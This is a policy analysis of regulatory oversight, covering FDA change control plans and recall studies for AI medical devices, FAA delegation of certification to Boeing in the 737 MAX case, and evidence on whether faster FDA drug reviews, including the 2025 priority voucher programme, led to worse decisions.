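FDA designed its device rules for products that stay much the same after approval. When a company makes a significant change, it generally has to file again. In 2025 FDA authorised 41 original premarket approvals (PMAs) and 2,210 PMA supplements, according to the consultancy Emergo by UL, so even for high-risk devices it mostly reviews changes. Frequent retraining of AI models could add many more supplements.

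A predetermined change control plan is meant to prevent that. FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. The company submits the plan with the original device, and if FDA authorises it, the company can later make the planned changes without filing again. The plan's three parts describe the changes, set out how the company will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Each change must stay within the device's intended use and leave the device at least as safe and effective as before.

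In a hypothetical case, FDA clears version 1 of a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans after it finds 184 of 200 bleeds in a test. A plan approved in advance lets the company retrain the program on scans from new hospitals and new brands of scanner. On a fresh set of scans, each new version must find at least 180 of 200 bleeds, the minimum FDA accepted for version 1, without raising more false alarms.

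| Version | Change | Bleeds found | What happens | What FDA reviews before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | 184 of 200 | FDA clears it | Test results and the plan |
| 2 | Scans from ten more hospitals | 186 of 200 | Company releases it | Nothing new |
| 3 | A new brand of scanner | 181 of 200 | Company releases it | Nothing new |
| 4 | More recent scans | 177 of 200 | Company may not release it | Nothing new |
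| 5 | Also detects skull fractures | 185 of 200 | Company must file again | A new submission |

The reviewer has seen how version 1 performed, which kinds of change the company may make and what test each version must pass. But hospitals are now using version 3, and the reviewer has not seen the scans used to train it, its test results or the failed version 4. FDA can inspect the company's records later, but only the company checked that version 3 followed the plan before releasing it.

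Chance makes that check less reliable. If retraining lowered the program's true detection rate to 88 percent, it would have about a 23 percent chance of finding at least 180 of 200 bleeds and passing. If the company made five such versions and tested each on fresh scans, the chance that at least one would pass is about 73 percent. With 1,000 bleeds in the test and the same 90 percent minimum, a single version would have less than a 3 percent chance of passing. The reviewer can greatly reduce the problem by requiring a larger test and a record of every failed attempt, but has to anticipate the need for these before authorising the plan.

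### What the recall studies found

If clearance by similarity lets through poorly tested AI devices, companies may have to recall more of them. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with FDA's recall database in November 2024. It found that 60 devices, or 6.3 percent, had been recalled. These accounted for 182 recall events, counting each pairing of a device with a recall number as one event. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of those events.

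Of the 182 recall events, 79 (43 percent) came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share reported for 510(k) devices in general. This is weaker evidence of early failure than it seems, because FDA had cleared many of the AI devices too recently for a late recall to have happened. The estimated chance that a device would be recalled in its first year was 3.4 percent.

Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, clearance period and medical specialty. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may press these companies to launch early, but large companies may also have more devices in use, and so more users to notice faults. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm"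 the study's numbers.

A later study of largely the same devices, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller effect. It followed 903 devices until August 2024, by which time companies had recalled 43. The recall rate was 7.8 percent for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6 percent for devices with one, but most of the gap disappeared after adjustment for other features. For a typical device that combined software with hardware, the estimated chance of recall within a year was 4.9 percent without a study and 3.7 percent with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely.

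Hardware seems to matter more. Companies recalled 12.1 percent of the devices that combined software and hardware but only 2.1 percent of standalone programs. The lower rate offers limited reassurance about software that can be written and changed quickly, because a company can often fix a fault with an update and never call it a recall. Lee and colleagues could not count such fixes.

Neither study examined the recalled devices' predicates, so neither can show whether faults pass along a chain of comparisons. Recalls also cover only problems that somebody noticed. Lunde could link only 34 of 1,357 AI devices to registered prospective trials, and three to research on outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. A tumour detector doesn't always need a trial that measures deaths, because evidence of accuracy can be enough if doctors already know how to treat what it finds. But if a program's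 accuracy slowly declines at a hospital that never measures it, there may be no recall.

### Approving a process instead of each product

The best argument for change plans is that they make better use of a reviewer's time. Ten updates would otherwise take ten 510(k) reviews, while one plan covering them takes a single, more careful review. The company also has to commit to a test before it knows the result, which makes it harder to pick a flattering one afterwards. And patients may be safer if a company can fix a known weakness at once. Without a plan, it would have to wait 144 days for clearance, and might leave the weakness in place instead.

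The RealClearHealth article similarly argues for spreading oversight over a device's whole life. It compares AI with doctors, who have to renew their licences and credentials throughout their careers. It also says that Harrison.ai's X-ray program is sold abroad to identify 124 findings but is authorised in the US for only five. Both doctors who wrote the article have ties to the company, and sale abroad doesn't prove that the program detects all 124 findings well. Still, a regulator will struggle with software that has a hundred functions if it reviews each one separately.

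However, a mistake in a plan affects every version the company makes under it. Suppose the test for brain bleeds includes no children, and a reviewer has a one in ten chance of overlooking this. If three reviewers assessed versions 1 to 3 independently, the chance that all of them would overlook it is one in a thousand. Under a single plan, which is reviewed only once, the chance stays at one in ten. Real reviewers tend to repeat each other's oversights, so separate reviews would reduce the risk by less than this example suggests.

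Oversight then depends on what happens after release, where FDA is least prepared. Kim argues that the agency has a poor record of monitoring products on the market and stepping in promptly. In September 2025 FDA was still asking the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. Congress has since told the agency to report whether it needs new legal powers to do so. According to a review that Healthcare Brew cites, AI programs with strong results before sale often do worse in varied clinical settings.

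Change plans also suit only some kinds of AI output. They suit the brain-scan program because every version answers the same question, experts can establish the right answer for each scan, and the company can restore the old version if the new one fails. An AI system that designs drugs meets none of these conditions, because each molecule may harm the body in its own way, there are no known answers to test it against, and withdrawing a drug can't undo the liver failure it caused. FDA could reasonably approve a method for updating one product, but if it approved a drug-designing system once and accepted whatever the system produced, it would no longer have the evidence on which drug approval depends.

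Even for software, a plan would provide much stronger oversight if the permission expired. Lee and colleagues suggest time-limited clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirmatory data. If FDA applied that to change plans, a company would have to show regularly how its current version performed in hospitals or lose the right to release further updates.

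## Aircraft: certification done largely by the manufacturer

A change plan lets a device maker check its own updates against a test that the FDA has approved. Aircraft makers do far more of their own checking. Boeing employees acting for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, make most of the formal findings that a new Boeing design meets the safety rules, because the FAA has too few engineers to make them all. American airlines built an exceptional safety record under this system. But the FAA also used it to approve the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

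### How a design gets its certificate

A manufacturer needs a type certificate for the design of a new aircraft, and each aircraft it builds then needs its own airworthiness certificate. The FAA's *Original Design Approval Process* divides type certification into five phases. The company first explains its concept, so that the FAA can spot unfamiliar technology early. The two sides then settle which safety rules apply, and the FAA writes special conditions for features that the rules don't cover. Next they agree on how the company will show that it meets each rule, for instance by calculation or a flight test, and which findings its own staff may make. The fourth phase is the testing and analysis, which ends with the type certificate. In the last phase, the company and the FAA monitor the aircraft in service.

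The FAA says a new aircraft type takes five to nine years to certify, and an amended type (a new version of an approved aircraft) takes three to five. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) allows five years for large aircraft and can extend that, according to its *Aircraft certification*. Each agency also validates the other's certificates, which gives a second regulator some chance to catch what the first missed.

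The FAA certified the 737 MAX as an amended version of the 737, which it had first certified half a century earlier. Boeing applied in January 2012 and received the certificate in March 2017. For an amended type, the FAA concentrates on what has changed, and it can excuse the company from newer rules that would be impractical to meet. It excused Boeing from fitting the MAX with a modern crew-alerting system, which helps pilots decide which of several warnings to deal with first.

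### Employees who act for the regulator

The FAA has delegated some of its work to outsiders since the 1920s. It used to appoint individual engineers as designees, who regularly dealt with a contact at the agency even if a manufacturer paid their salaries. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization, under which a company such as Boeing appoints and manages its own designees. Boeing's managers and advisers then acted as intermediaries between the designees and the FAA's specialists, partly to spare the specialists from too many questions.

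The FAA was supposed to delegate routine work and keep new or safety-critical features for its own engineers. On the 737 MAX it delegated 28 of 87 tasks at first (32 percent), but 79 of 91 by November 2016 (87 percent), according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing was not unusual, since four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification work on their own aircraft in 2018. These percentages count a minor fitting and a flight-control analysis equally, so they don't show how much of the risk the FAA delegated.

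The FAA's Boeing office had about 45 employees to oversee some 1,500 designees. Only 24 of the employees were engineers, a ratio of more than 60 designees per engineer, and only six of those engineers were senior. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel the FAA commissioned after the crashes, found that the office had two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new to the work.

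### How MCAS changed

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position on the wing, and they made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS pushed it down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

MCAS was originally able to act only at high speed, in manoeuvres that airline passengers rarely experience, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing also let MCAS act at low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS on the MAX could activate repeatedly and relied on one of the aircraft's two angle sensors at a time. The version on a Boeing military tanker, by contrast, used at least two sensors,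 activated only once per event and let the pilot override it by pulling back on the controls.

In its hazard assessment, Boeing did not rate an unwanted activation as dangerous enough to require a second sensor. It counted on pilots to react in time, and federal guidelines assume a reaction within four seconds.

| Date | What happened at Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic" | Nothing, since no rule required Boeing to report it |
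| June 2013 | Employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the older "speed trim" system, to avoid extra certification work and pilot training | The description, but apparently not the reason for it |
| 30 March 2016 | Managers approved the stronger MCAS, and hours later Boeing's chief technical pilot asked to remove MCAS from the flight manual | The request, which an official granted without knowing about the redesign |
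| June 2016 | An engineer asked whether repeated activations were a safety issue, and a colleague thought not | Nothing from the designee who had raised similar concerns |
| November 2016 to January 2017 | Boeing submitted revised safety analyses for the two systems that included MCAS | Both analyses, but the FAA handed their final approval to Boeing |

Boeing disclosed some information about MCAS to the FAA. It told the House committee that it had informed regulators of the wider operating range "on numerous occasions", and that FAA staff had watched the stronger version in flight tests. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not updated the certification plans and some of the safety documents to describe the change. Different FAA offices held different pieces of information, and nobody put them together. The FAA uses documents called issue papers to work through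 difficult features. It wrote 88 of them on the MAX, and none was specifically about MCAS.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta set off MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. The same aircraft had nearly crashed the day before, but a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit worked out which switches would cut power to the stabiliser. That crew did not record that they had used the switches. On 10 March 2019 another false reading brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people. China, the EU and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March.

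### What the investigations concluded

The House committee blamed faulty technical assumptions, Boeing's lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Democratic staff wrote its report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But less political investigators confirmed its main findings about the FAA. The Transportation Department inspector general's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes* (2021) found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It also criticised the FAA's guidance on adding new technology to old aircraft models.

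A special committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary reported that all the experts it interviewed said an entirely new type certificate would not have helped. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX called this "utterly incorrect", because a new certificate would have required modern crew alerts. Even with a new certificate, the FAA would have needed to know how MCAS worked to ask the right questions about it.

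The designees knew more about the problem than the FAA did. One of them asked in December 2015 whether a single faulty sensor could set off MCAS. The House committee also found that four designees knew about the ten-second simulator result, and it found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the designees who responded reported "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey doesn't prove that pressure silenced these designees, and they often had no legal duty to pass on what they knew. In an unfinished internal review after the first crash, the FAA found gaps in what Boeing had told it but no "noncompliances".

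### The 2020 reform law

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate findings on a critical new design feature until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. It must also approve each new designee, and it can fine companies whose managers interfere with designees' work. A 2022 FAA policy also requires companies to investigate and report alleged interference, and lets designees speak to FAA certification staff at any time.

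These rules address the main failures in the MAX case. Under them, Boeing would have had to explain what MCAS could do, and the FAA would have had to examine the assumption that pilots would respond in time. But the FAA still needs people who can use the information. In the 2021 report, the inspector general doubted that the FAA's oversight could identify future high-risk problems among Boeing's designees. The FAA accepted all 14 of the report's recommendations.

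Even tests run by the regulator may not be independent of the manufacturer. After the MAX crashes, the FAA ran simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure as part of returning the plane to service. Senate Commerce Committee staff reported that Boeing had improperly influenced those tests.

The law also required an expert panel on Boeing's safety culture. Its 24 members made 53 recommendations in February 2024. They found a gap between what senior managers and other employees said about safety, and concluded that Boeing could still retaliate against designees through their pay, although a reorganisation had made this harder.

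A month earlier, a panel had blown off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. The cause was a manufacturing failure rather than a design flaw, so the reforms to design approval could hardly have prevented it. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) judged the FAA's oversight of production "not effective". AIN's *DOT IG* (2024) reports that the FAA neither used data to decide what to audit nor designed its audits to give a comprehensive assessment.

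### What Boeing has regained

The FAA took over the final checks on finished 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and on 787s in 2022. From September 2025, the FAA and Boeing alternated weeks doing these checks. In July 2026, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for all its new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft because government and company inspectors had been reaching similar findings, as Funk (2026) reports in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*. Walsh (2026) says in *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* that the decision resulted from an eight-month safety review.

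Alternating weeks was a sensible test because it gave the FAA its own results to compare with Boeing's. But Boeing knew it was being tested, so the results are weaker evidence of how it will behave once the comparison stops. The FAA says its inspectors will now have more time to look for defects earlier in production. It has also raised its monthly limit on MAX production, imposed after the Alaska Airlines accident, from 38 to 47.

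Boeing has therefore regained the authority to certify individual aircraft built to an approved design. The July decision does not let it approve new designs, and the 2020 law still limits what the FAA can delegate in design approval. However, the FAA wants to make certifying new airliners faster and cheaper, according to Flying's *FAA Plans to Streamline Aircraft Certification Process*, while Boeing faces delays to two more MAX versions and the larger 777X.

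### Software that nobody wrote line by line

Regulators want the chance of a failure that could destroy an airliner to be less than about one in a billion per flight hour. Testing alone can't show this. To be 95 percent confident of meeting that target, a company would need about three billion flight hours without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many.

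The industry standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, requires companies to show that they built the program carefully. Engineers write down what the system must do and break this into detailed requirements. They trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and trace the code back to the requirements to make sure that all of it has a purpose. For the most critical software, the tests must also show that each condition in the code can change a decision on its own.

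This method is good at finding code that departs from its specification, but it can't be used to judge whether the specification is wise. MCAS did what its designers intended when it pushed the nose down in response to a sensor reading of a steep angle. The mistakes were trusting one sensor and expecting too much of the pilots.

Even tracing is difficult with learned systems. The behaviour of a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image, for example, depends on millions of numbers set during training, and no engineer can link any one of them to a particular requirement. Running every line of code in tests proves little, because processing a single image may run them all. The training images also partly replace the written specification. If none of them shows a snow-covered runway, the network may fail on one without violating any written requirement.

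EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning proposes "learning assurance" instead. The company defines the conditions in which the system will work, shows that its data represent them, and tests how well the trained model performs on data not used to train it. The paper covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, not ones that act without human oversight. In November 2025 EASA followed it with its first formal regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is less detailed. It distinguishes models that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in service, and favours starting with low-risk uses.

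A fixed model gives the regulator a definite product to test. But learning assurance requires a reviewer to judge whether millions of examples represent all the conditions an aircraft will meet, and the manufacturer's staff will usually know the data much better than the FAA does. The FAA would therefore have a strong reason to delegate review of the kind of new technology it is supposed to examine itself.

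### The case for delegation

The practical case for delegation is strong. The FAA's certification service has more than 1,300 technical staff to cover nearly all American civil aircraft, engines and propellers. Boeing alone has more designees than that. To replace Boeing's designees, the FAA would have to more than double that staff, and many of the best candidates already work for manufacturers. Company engineers also know their products better than visiting inspectors do. Europe and other countries delegate for similar reasons.

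Direct government review can also fail. After batteries on two 787s caught fire in 2013, the National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of a battery fire, and that the FAA had reviewed the assessment without noticing the omission.

The FAA also points to aviation's safety record. Deaths per 100 million passengers on American commercial flights fell by 95 percent in the two decades before 2018, and American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018. This shows that flying can be very safe under extensive delegation. It is weaker evidence for the current form of delegation, because many of the aircraft then in service were certified under the older system, and pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also contributed to the record. The figures also leave out both MAX crashes, since the airlines were foreign.

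### When delegated review is real oversight

A simple model helps to show what matters most. Suppose a design has a dangerous flaw. Designees notice it with probability a and, if they do, tell the regulator with probability r. The flaw lies in work that the regulator kept for itself with probability s, in which case the regulator finds it with probability d. If the two checks are independent, the chance that the flaw gets through is

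(1 − ar)(1 − sd).

The table uses assumed values of 90 percent for a and 80 percent for d. The first two columns use the shares of tasks that the FAA kept on the MAX at the start and in November 2016, as if the flaw were equally likely to be in any task. In the last column, the regulator keeps few tasks but has chosen the right ones.

| | Regulator keeps 68% of tasks | Regulator keeps 13% of tasks | Regulator keeps the dangerous tasks |
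|---|---|---|---|
| Designees report every flaw they notice | 4.6% | 8.9% | 2% |
| Designees report 60% of them | 21% | 41% | 9.2% |

Heavy delegation can work if the regulator keeps the dangerous tasks for itself and designees can speak freely. The regulator can choose those tasks only if the company has to report every important change, including late ones like the MCAS redesign. The regulator also needs its own engineers who can challenge the company's assumptions, and senior officials who will support them. The House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their specialists in Boeing's favour on a rudder-cable problem on the MAX and on lightning protection for the 787.

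If an AI system did the company's engineering, disclosure might become easier. The system could log every design change and alert the FAA whenever one affected a task the agency had kept for itself. The FAA could have learned from an automatic alert in March 2016 that MCAS had become more than four times as powerful. But the FAA would have to limit the alerts to important changes, or its engineers would soon have too many to read. People could still trace and test ordinary software that an AI system had written, and they could still fly the finished aircraft.

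Preserving the designees' understanding would be harder. The Boeing designee who asked about faulty sensors knew enough about MCAS to see the danger. People who only sign off an AI system's calculations may never think to ask such a question. If *a* fell from 90 to 30 percent, the chance of missing a flaw would rise from 2 to 14 percent, even if the regulator kept the right tasks and designees reported everything. If the FAA instead kept a random 13 percent of tasks, the chance would be 63 percent.

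A second AI system could check the first, but it could not replace the designee as an accountable person. The FAA could instead question designees about their findings without warning, much as Bodkin and colleagues propose for researchers at AI companies, and take back the work of designees who could not explain their findings. The FAA would need enough engineers to do that work itself, or the company would have to wait.

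## Whether faster drug reviews have led to worse decisions

Few applicants or politicians will accept a long wait, and the United States has been trying to shorten its drug reviews since 1992. A regulator can decide sooner by hiring more reviewers, cutting the time when nobody is working on a file, or accepting less evidence. If reviewers are given a deadline without any of these changes, they may read less carefully. Most reforms combine several of the changes, so researchers often can't tell which one caused a good or bad result.

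### Fees in exchange for deadlines

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies began paying toward FDA's reviews, and the agency agreed in return to decide most applications by set deadlines. FDA at first aimed to decide standard applications within 12 months and priority ones within six, and later cut the standard target to ten. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

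FDA can meet a deadline by either approving or rejecting a drug, so reviewers who still have doubts can reject it. No law forces FDA to meet the deadlines, but Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the agency would not want to ask for them with a record of missed deadlines. Critics also say the fees give companies influence over FDA, which is a separate question from whether reviewers are rushed.

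The fees also paid for many more reviewers. More staff should improve decisions and tight deadlines might worsen them, so the law's overall record doesn't show what either change did by itself.

### Approvals just before the deadline

In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who wrote FDA's history, published a study with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on drugs that FDA had approved in the last two months before a deadline. Of these drugs, 14 percent, compared with 3 percent of others, later left the market for safety reasons or received a black-box warning, the strongest warning on a drug label.

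FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a deputy director of its drug centre, objected that FDA approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

Carpenter accepted some of the FDA's corrections but not its conclusion. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* reports that in the revised analysis of approvals from 1993 to 2005, 15 percent of 88 deadline drugs had serious problems, compared with 5 percent of 226 others. Deadline approvals make up only 28 percent of these drugs, which is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's "vast majority", so the two sides evidently classified drugs differently. In KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admits omitting "four or five" black-box warnings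 and says the FDA missed "a whole bunch".

Such errors matter because the percentages represent only about 13 deadline drugs and 11 others. If the FDA actually approved four of those 13 at another time, the percentages would be 11 and 7, a smaller gap that could easily be due to chance.

In 2012, Carpenter and three other colleagues again linked deadlines to safety problems. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli re-examined the link after correcting what they considered clear errors in the data and adding other plausible causes. They found it neither robust nor statistically significant. Lanthier and Nardinelli had also signed FDA's 2008 letter disputing the original study, so both sides were defending earlier positions.

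Even with perfect data, the comparison would be hard to interpret. A drug with troubling side effects takes longer to review, so it is more likely to still be under review at the deadline. It is also more likely to cause safety problems later, however carefully the FDA reviews it.

In a 2017 *JAMA* study, Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 new drugs that FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third later had a safety event (a withdrawal, a new black-box warning or a less serious safety notice). Drugs approved close to the deadline had events at 1.9 times the rate of other drugs, but drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of those that took longer. FDA probably gets through strong, simple applications fastest, so a quick decision is not a bad sign in itself. Reviews still unfinished as the deadline approaches are more worrying. Time pressure has a similar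 effect on patent examiners, who grant more patents when they have fewer hours for each one.

### What patients gained and lost

In 2008, Tomas Philipson and three co-authors estimated that the user-fee law had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by getting drugs to patients sooner. They also estimated that drugs that companies submitted under the law and later withdrew for safety reasons had led to the loss of at most 56,000 years of life. Philipson's later estimates of the cost of delay are larger, running to trillions of dollars.

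Even the lowest estimate of the gain is two and a half times the highest estimate of the loss. But Philipson and colleagues estimated the gain by converting the economic value of earlier sales, including companies' profits, into years of life, not by counting lives saved. Their estimate of the loss covers only withdrawn drugs, so it leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market with stronger warnings. The result is good evidence that the law as a whole did more good than harm. It can't show that the deadlines helped, because the extra reviewers alone might have produced most of the gain.

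Withdrawal rates haven't settled the question either. *How safe are new drugs?*, a study of drugs approved in Canada between 1990 and 2009, found that about 4.2 percent eventually left the market, with no difference between the four five-year periods. Reports of side effects rose ninefold from 1998 to 2011, while prescriptions only doubled. The study suggests that if monitoring improved while withdrawals stayed level, review may have become less strict. But better monitoring of equally risky drugs should have led to more withdrawals, so a level rate could also mean that the drugs became safer.

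Changes to drug labels are more common than withdrawals, so they give researchers more data. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI, 2026), a consumer group, cites a study of drugs approved between 1997 and 2014. Drugs that went through FDA's expedited routes had a 38 percent higher rate of safety-related label changes than drugs that had a standard review. Those routes include some that reduce the evidence required and some that shorten the review, so the figure doesn't show whether weaker evidence or faster review caused the difference. A label change can also mean that monitoring after approval is working.

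Faster reviews give American patients most new drugs first, but they also mean FDA can no longer expect side effects to show up in foreign patients while it is still reviewing a drug, as thalidomide's did in Europe. In 2025 the United States approved 70 percent of novel drugs before any other country did, according to FDA's *Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026).

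### Accelerated approval

Accelerated approval lets a company sell a drug on less evidence, but it doesn't give reviewers less time. FDA introduced it in 1992, largely in response to AIDS. The drug must treat a serious condition and improve a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, that is "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. The company must then confirm the benefit in a further trial, usually while the drug is already on sale. If the trial fails or the company doesn't conduct it properly, FDA can withdraw approval.

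Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff reported in *JAMA* in 2024 on 46 accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2017, each for a particular use of a cancer drug. FDA had converted 29 (63 percent) to regular approval, ten had been withdrawn, and seven were still undecided after more than five years. But only 20 of the 46 (43 percent) had been shown in a confirmatory trial to help patients live longer or better. The conversion rate is higher because FDA sometimes accepts another surrogate measure, such as the time before a tumour grows, as confirmation.

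The drugs in the 26 other approvals may still have helped some patients in ways that a small trial missed. But in Downing's study, drugs with accelerated approval had safety events at 2.2 times the rate of other drugs. This is the clearest sign in these studies that a faster approval route carries extra risk, though some of the risk comes from the serious diseases the drugs treat.

Withdrawing a drug can also take years. FDA approved Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A confirmatory trial of about 1,700 women found no benefit in 2019, but FDA did not remove the drug until 2023, after the manufacturer contested its removal. In *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns*, the health department's inspector general later examined 24 drugs and had concerns about three. Since the end of 2022, FDA has been able to require that a confirmatory trial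 be under way before it grants approval, which should prevent some of these delays.

AI-designed drugs could be especially hard to judge by this route. Tumour shrinkage has a long record as a surrogate in cancer research, but a drug aimed at a newly discovered mechanism may have no surrogate with a track record. Reviewers would then have to guess both whether the drug affects the surrogate and whether the surrogate predicts benefit to patients.

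### The national priority vouchers

In June 2025 FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, announced a programme to cut drug reviews from the usual 10 to 12 months to one or two months. A company could get a Commissioner's National Priority Voucher for a drug that addressed a health crisis, offered an innovative treatment or met a large unmet need. It could also get one for moving manufacturing to the United States or making a drug more affordable. The evidence required for approval stayed the same, according to FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, and the ordinary review centres still made the final decision. A council of senior officials discussed each drug with the reviewers first.

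The promised one or two months don't cover the whole review. Companies first send in material during a "pre-submission period" of about 60 days, according to FDA's *FAQs*. CSPI calculated how long the first seven approvals took from the day FDA announced the voucher.

| Drug | Use | Days from voucher to approval | Other fast routes the drug was on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bizengri | Bile duct cancer | 3 | Breakthrough therapy, priority review |
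| Augmentin XR | Bacterial infections | 54 | None |
| Tecvayli with daratumumab | Multiple myeloma | 80 | Breakthrough therapy, priority review |
| Hernexeos | Lung cancer | 112 | Breakthrough therapy, priority review, accelerated approval |
| Wegovy (higher dose) | Obesity | 133 | None |
| Foundayo | Obesity | 146 | None |
| Otarmeni | Genetic hearing loss | 189 | Fast track, accelerated approval |

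The average is 102 days, about as long as 60 days of pre-submission plus one or two months of review. But these aren't review times, because companies received vouchers at different stages. FDA must have done nearly all its work on Bizengri before awarding the voucher, and Otarmeni's maker may have needed months to finish its application. CSPI has asked FDA to publish the time from filing to decision for each drug.

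Supporters argue that the programme saves time without lowering standards. At a conference covered by Eglovitch (2026) in *DIA*, the policy analyst Kate Rawson said the programme removed "administrative dead space" between the end of a trial and the filing of an application. The regulatory scientist Lawrence Liberti said it and FDA's other fast routes shorten reviews. Several drugs were approved at least eight months sooner, according to McGovern (2026) in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*.

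Peter Stein, who led FDA's Office of New Drugs until 2025, told the same conference that expecting a thorough review in two months was almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers". FDA spends an average of 7,849 hours on a novel application. That is full-time work for four or five people over ten months, but a two-month review would need 23 people, or 11 if they started during the 60-day pre-submission period. A large team can share some of the work, but the doctor who has to judge whether the benefits outweigh the risks still needs time to understand the whole file.

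Assigning extra staff to one review also takes them away from others. CSPI cites a news report that FDA's dermatology division had to work exclusively on one voucher drug, bitopertin, and still asked for more time. Other companies' applications presumably waited. RAPS also relayed a report that managers had told reviewers they could skip critical steps, which would be a more serious problem than delays to other applications.

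Reviewers sometimes delayed decisions despite the deadlines. In January 2026 Reuters reported that they had delayed bitopertin, a drug for a rare blood disorder, by two weeks because of concerns about its trial data and potential for abuse. They also held up Sanofi's diabetes drug Tzield for more than a month after reports of side effects, including a death. According to Fierce Pharma's *Sanofi asks to pull Tzield bid from FDA's controversial CNPV program*, reviewers later decided that they could manage Tzield's risks through its label, and Sanofi said there was no established link between the drug and the death. The deadlines did not force FDA to approve every voucher drug, since CSPI lists bitopertin as the one drug in the program that FDA had turned down by May 2026.

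Much of the criticism concerned who got the vouchers. FDA published its selection considerations in January 2026, after it had chosen 18 of the eventual 22 drugs. CSPI could not find a stated reason for 13 of the 22, and ten belonged to companies that had made drug-pricing deals with the White House. Makary said in an FDA announcement (2025) that some companies had agreed to "increase affordability" or bring manufacturing home. Those aims may be worthwhile, but neither affects whether a drug works or how long reviewers need. American Action Forum's *Assessing the FDA's Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* describes fears that the vouchers could become a "lucrative gift" to favoured companies.

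Makary left FDA in May 2026, and the agency has since awarded no vouchers and disbanded the review council. In November, sources told reporters that FDA had shelved the programme and that new applications were not advancing. The health department says the pilot is continuing while FDA considers comments from a public hearing in June. By November, FDA had approved 12 of the 22 drugs, five of them after Makary left, and career scientists again controlled the timetable for the nine still under review, as McGovern reports.

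The programme was too small to show whether such fast reviews are safe. Suppose 5 percent of ordinary new drugs develop a serious safety problem and very fast review triples that to 15 percent. Among 12 drugs reviewed very fast, the chance of seeing no serious problems would be 14 percent, while among 12 ordinary drugs the chance of seeing at least one would be 46 percent. Researchers would need about 140 drugs in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting even a difference this large, and FDA's drug centre approves only about 50 novel drugs a year.

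### Starting human trials sooner

FDA has also tried to shorten the time before a drug's first trial in people. It formally launched the Expedited IND Pilot on 15 September 2026 (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). The stated reason was competition from China, which overtook the United States in share of the world's phase 1 trials in 2021.

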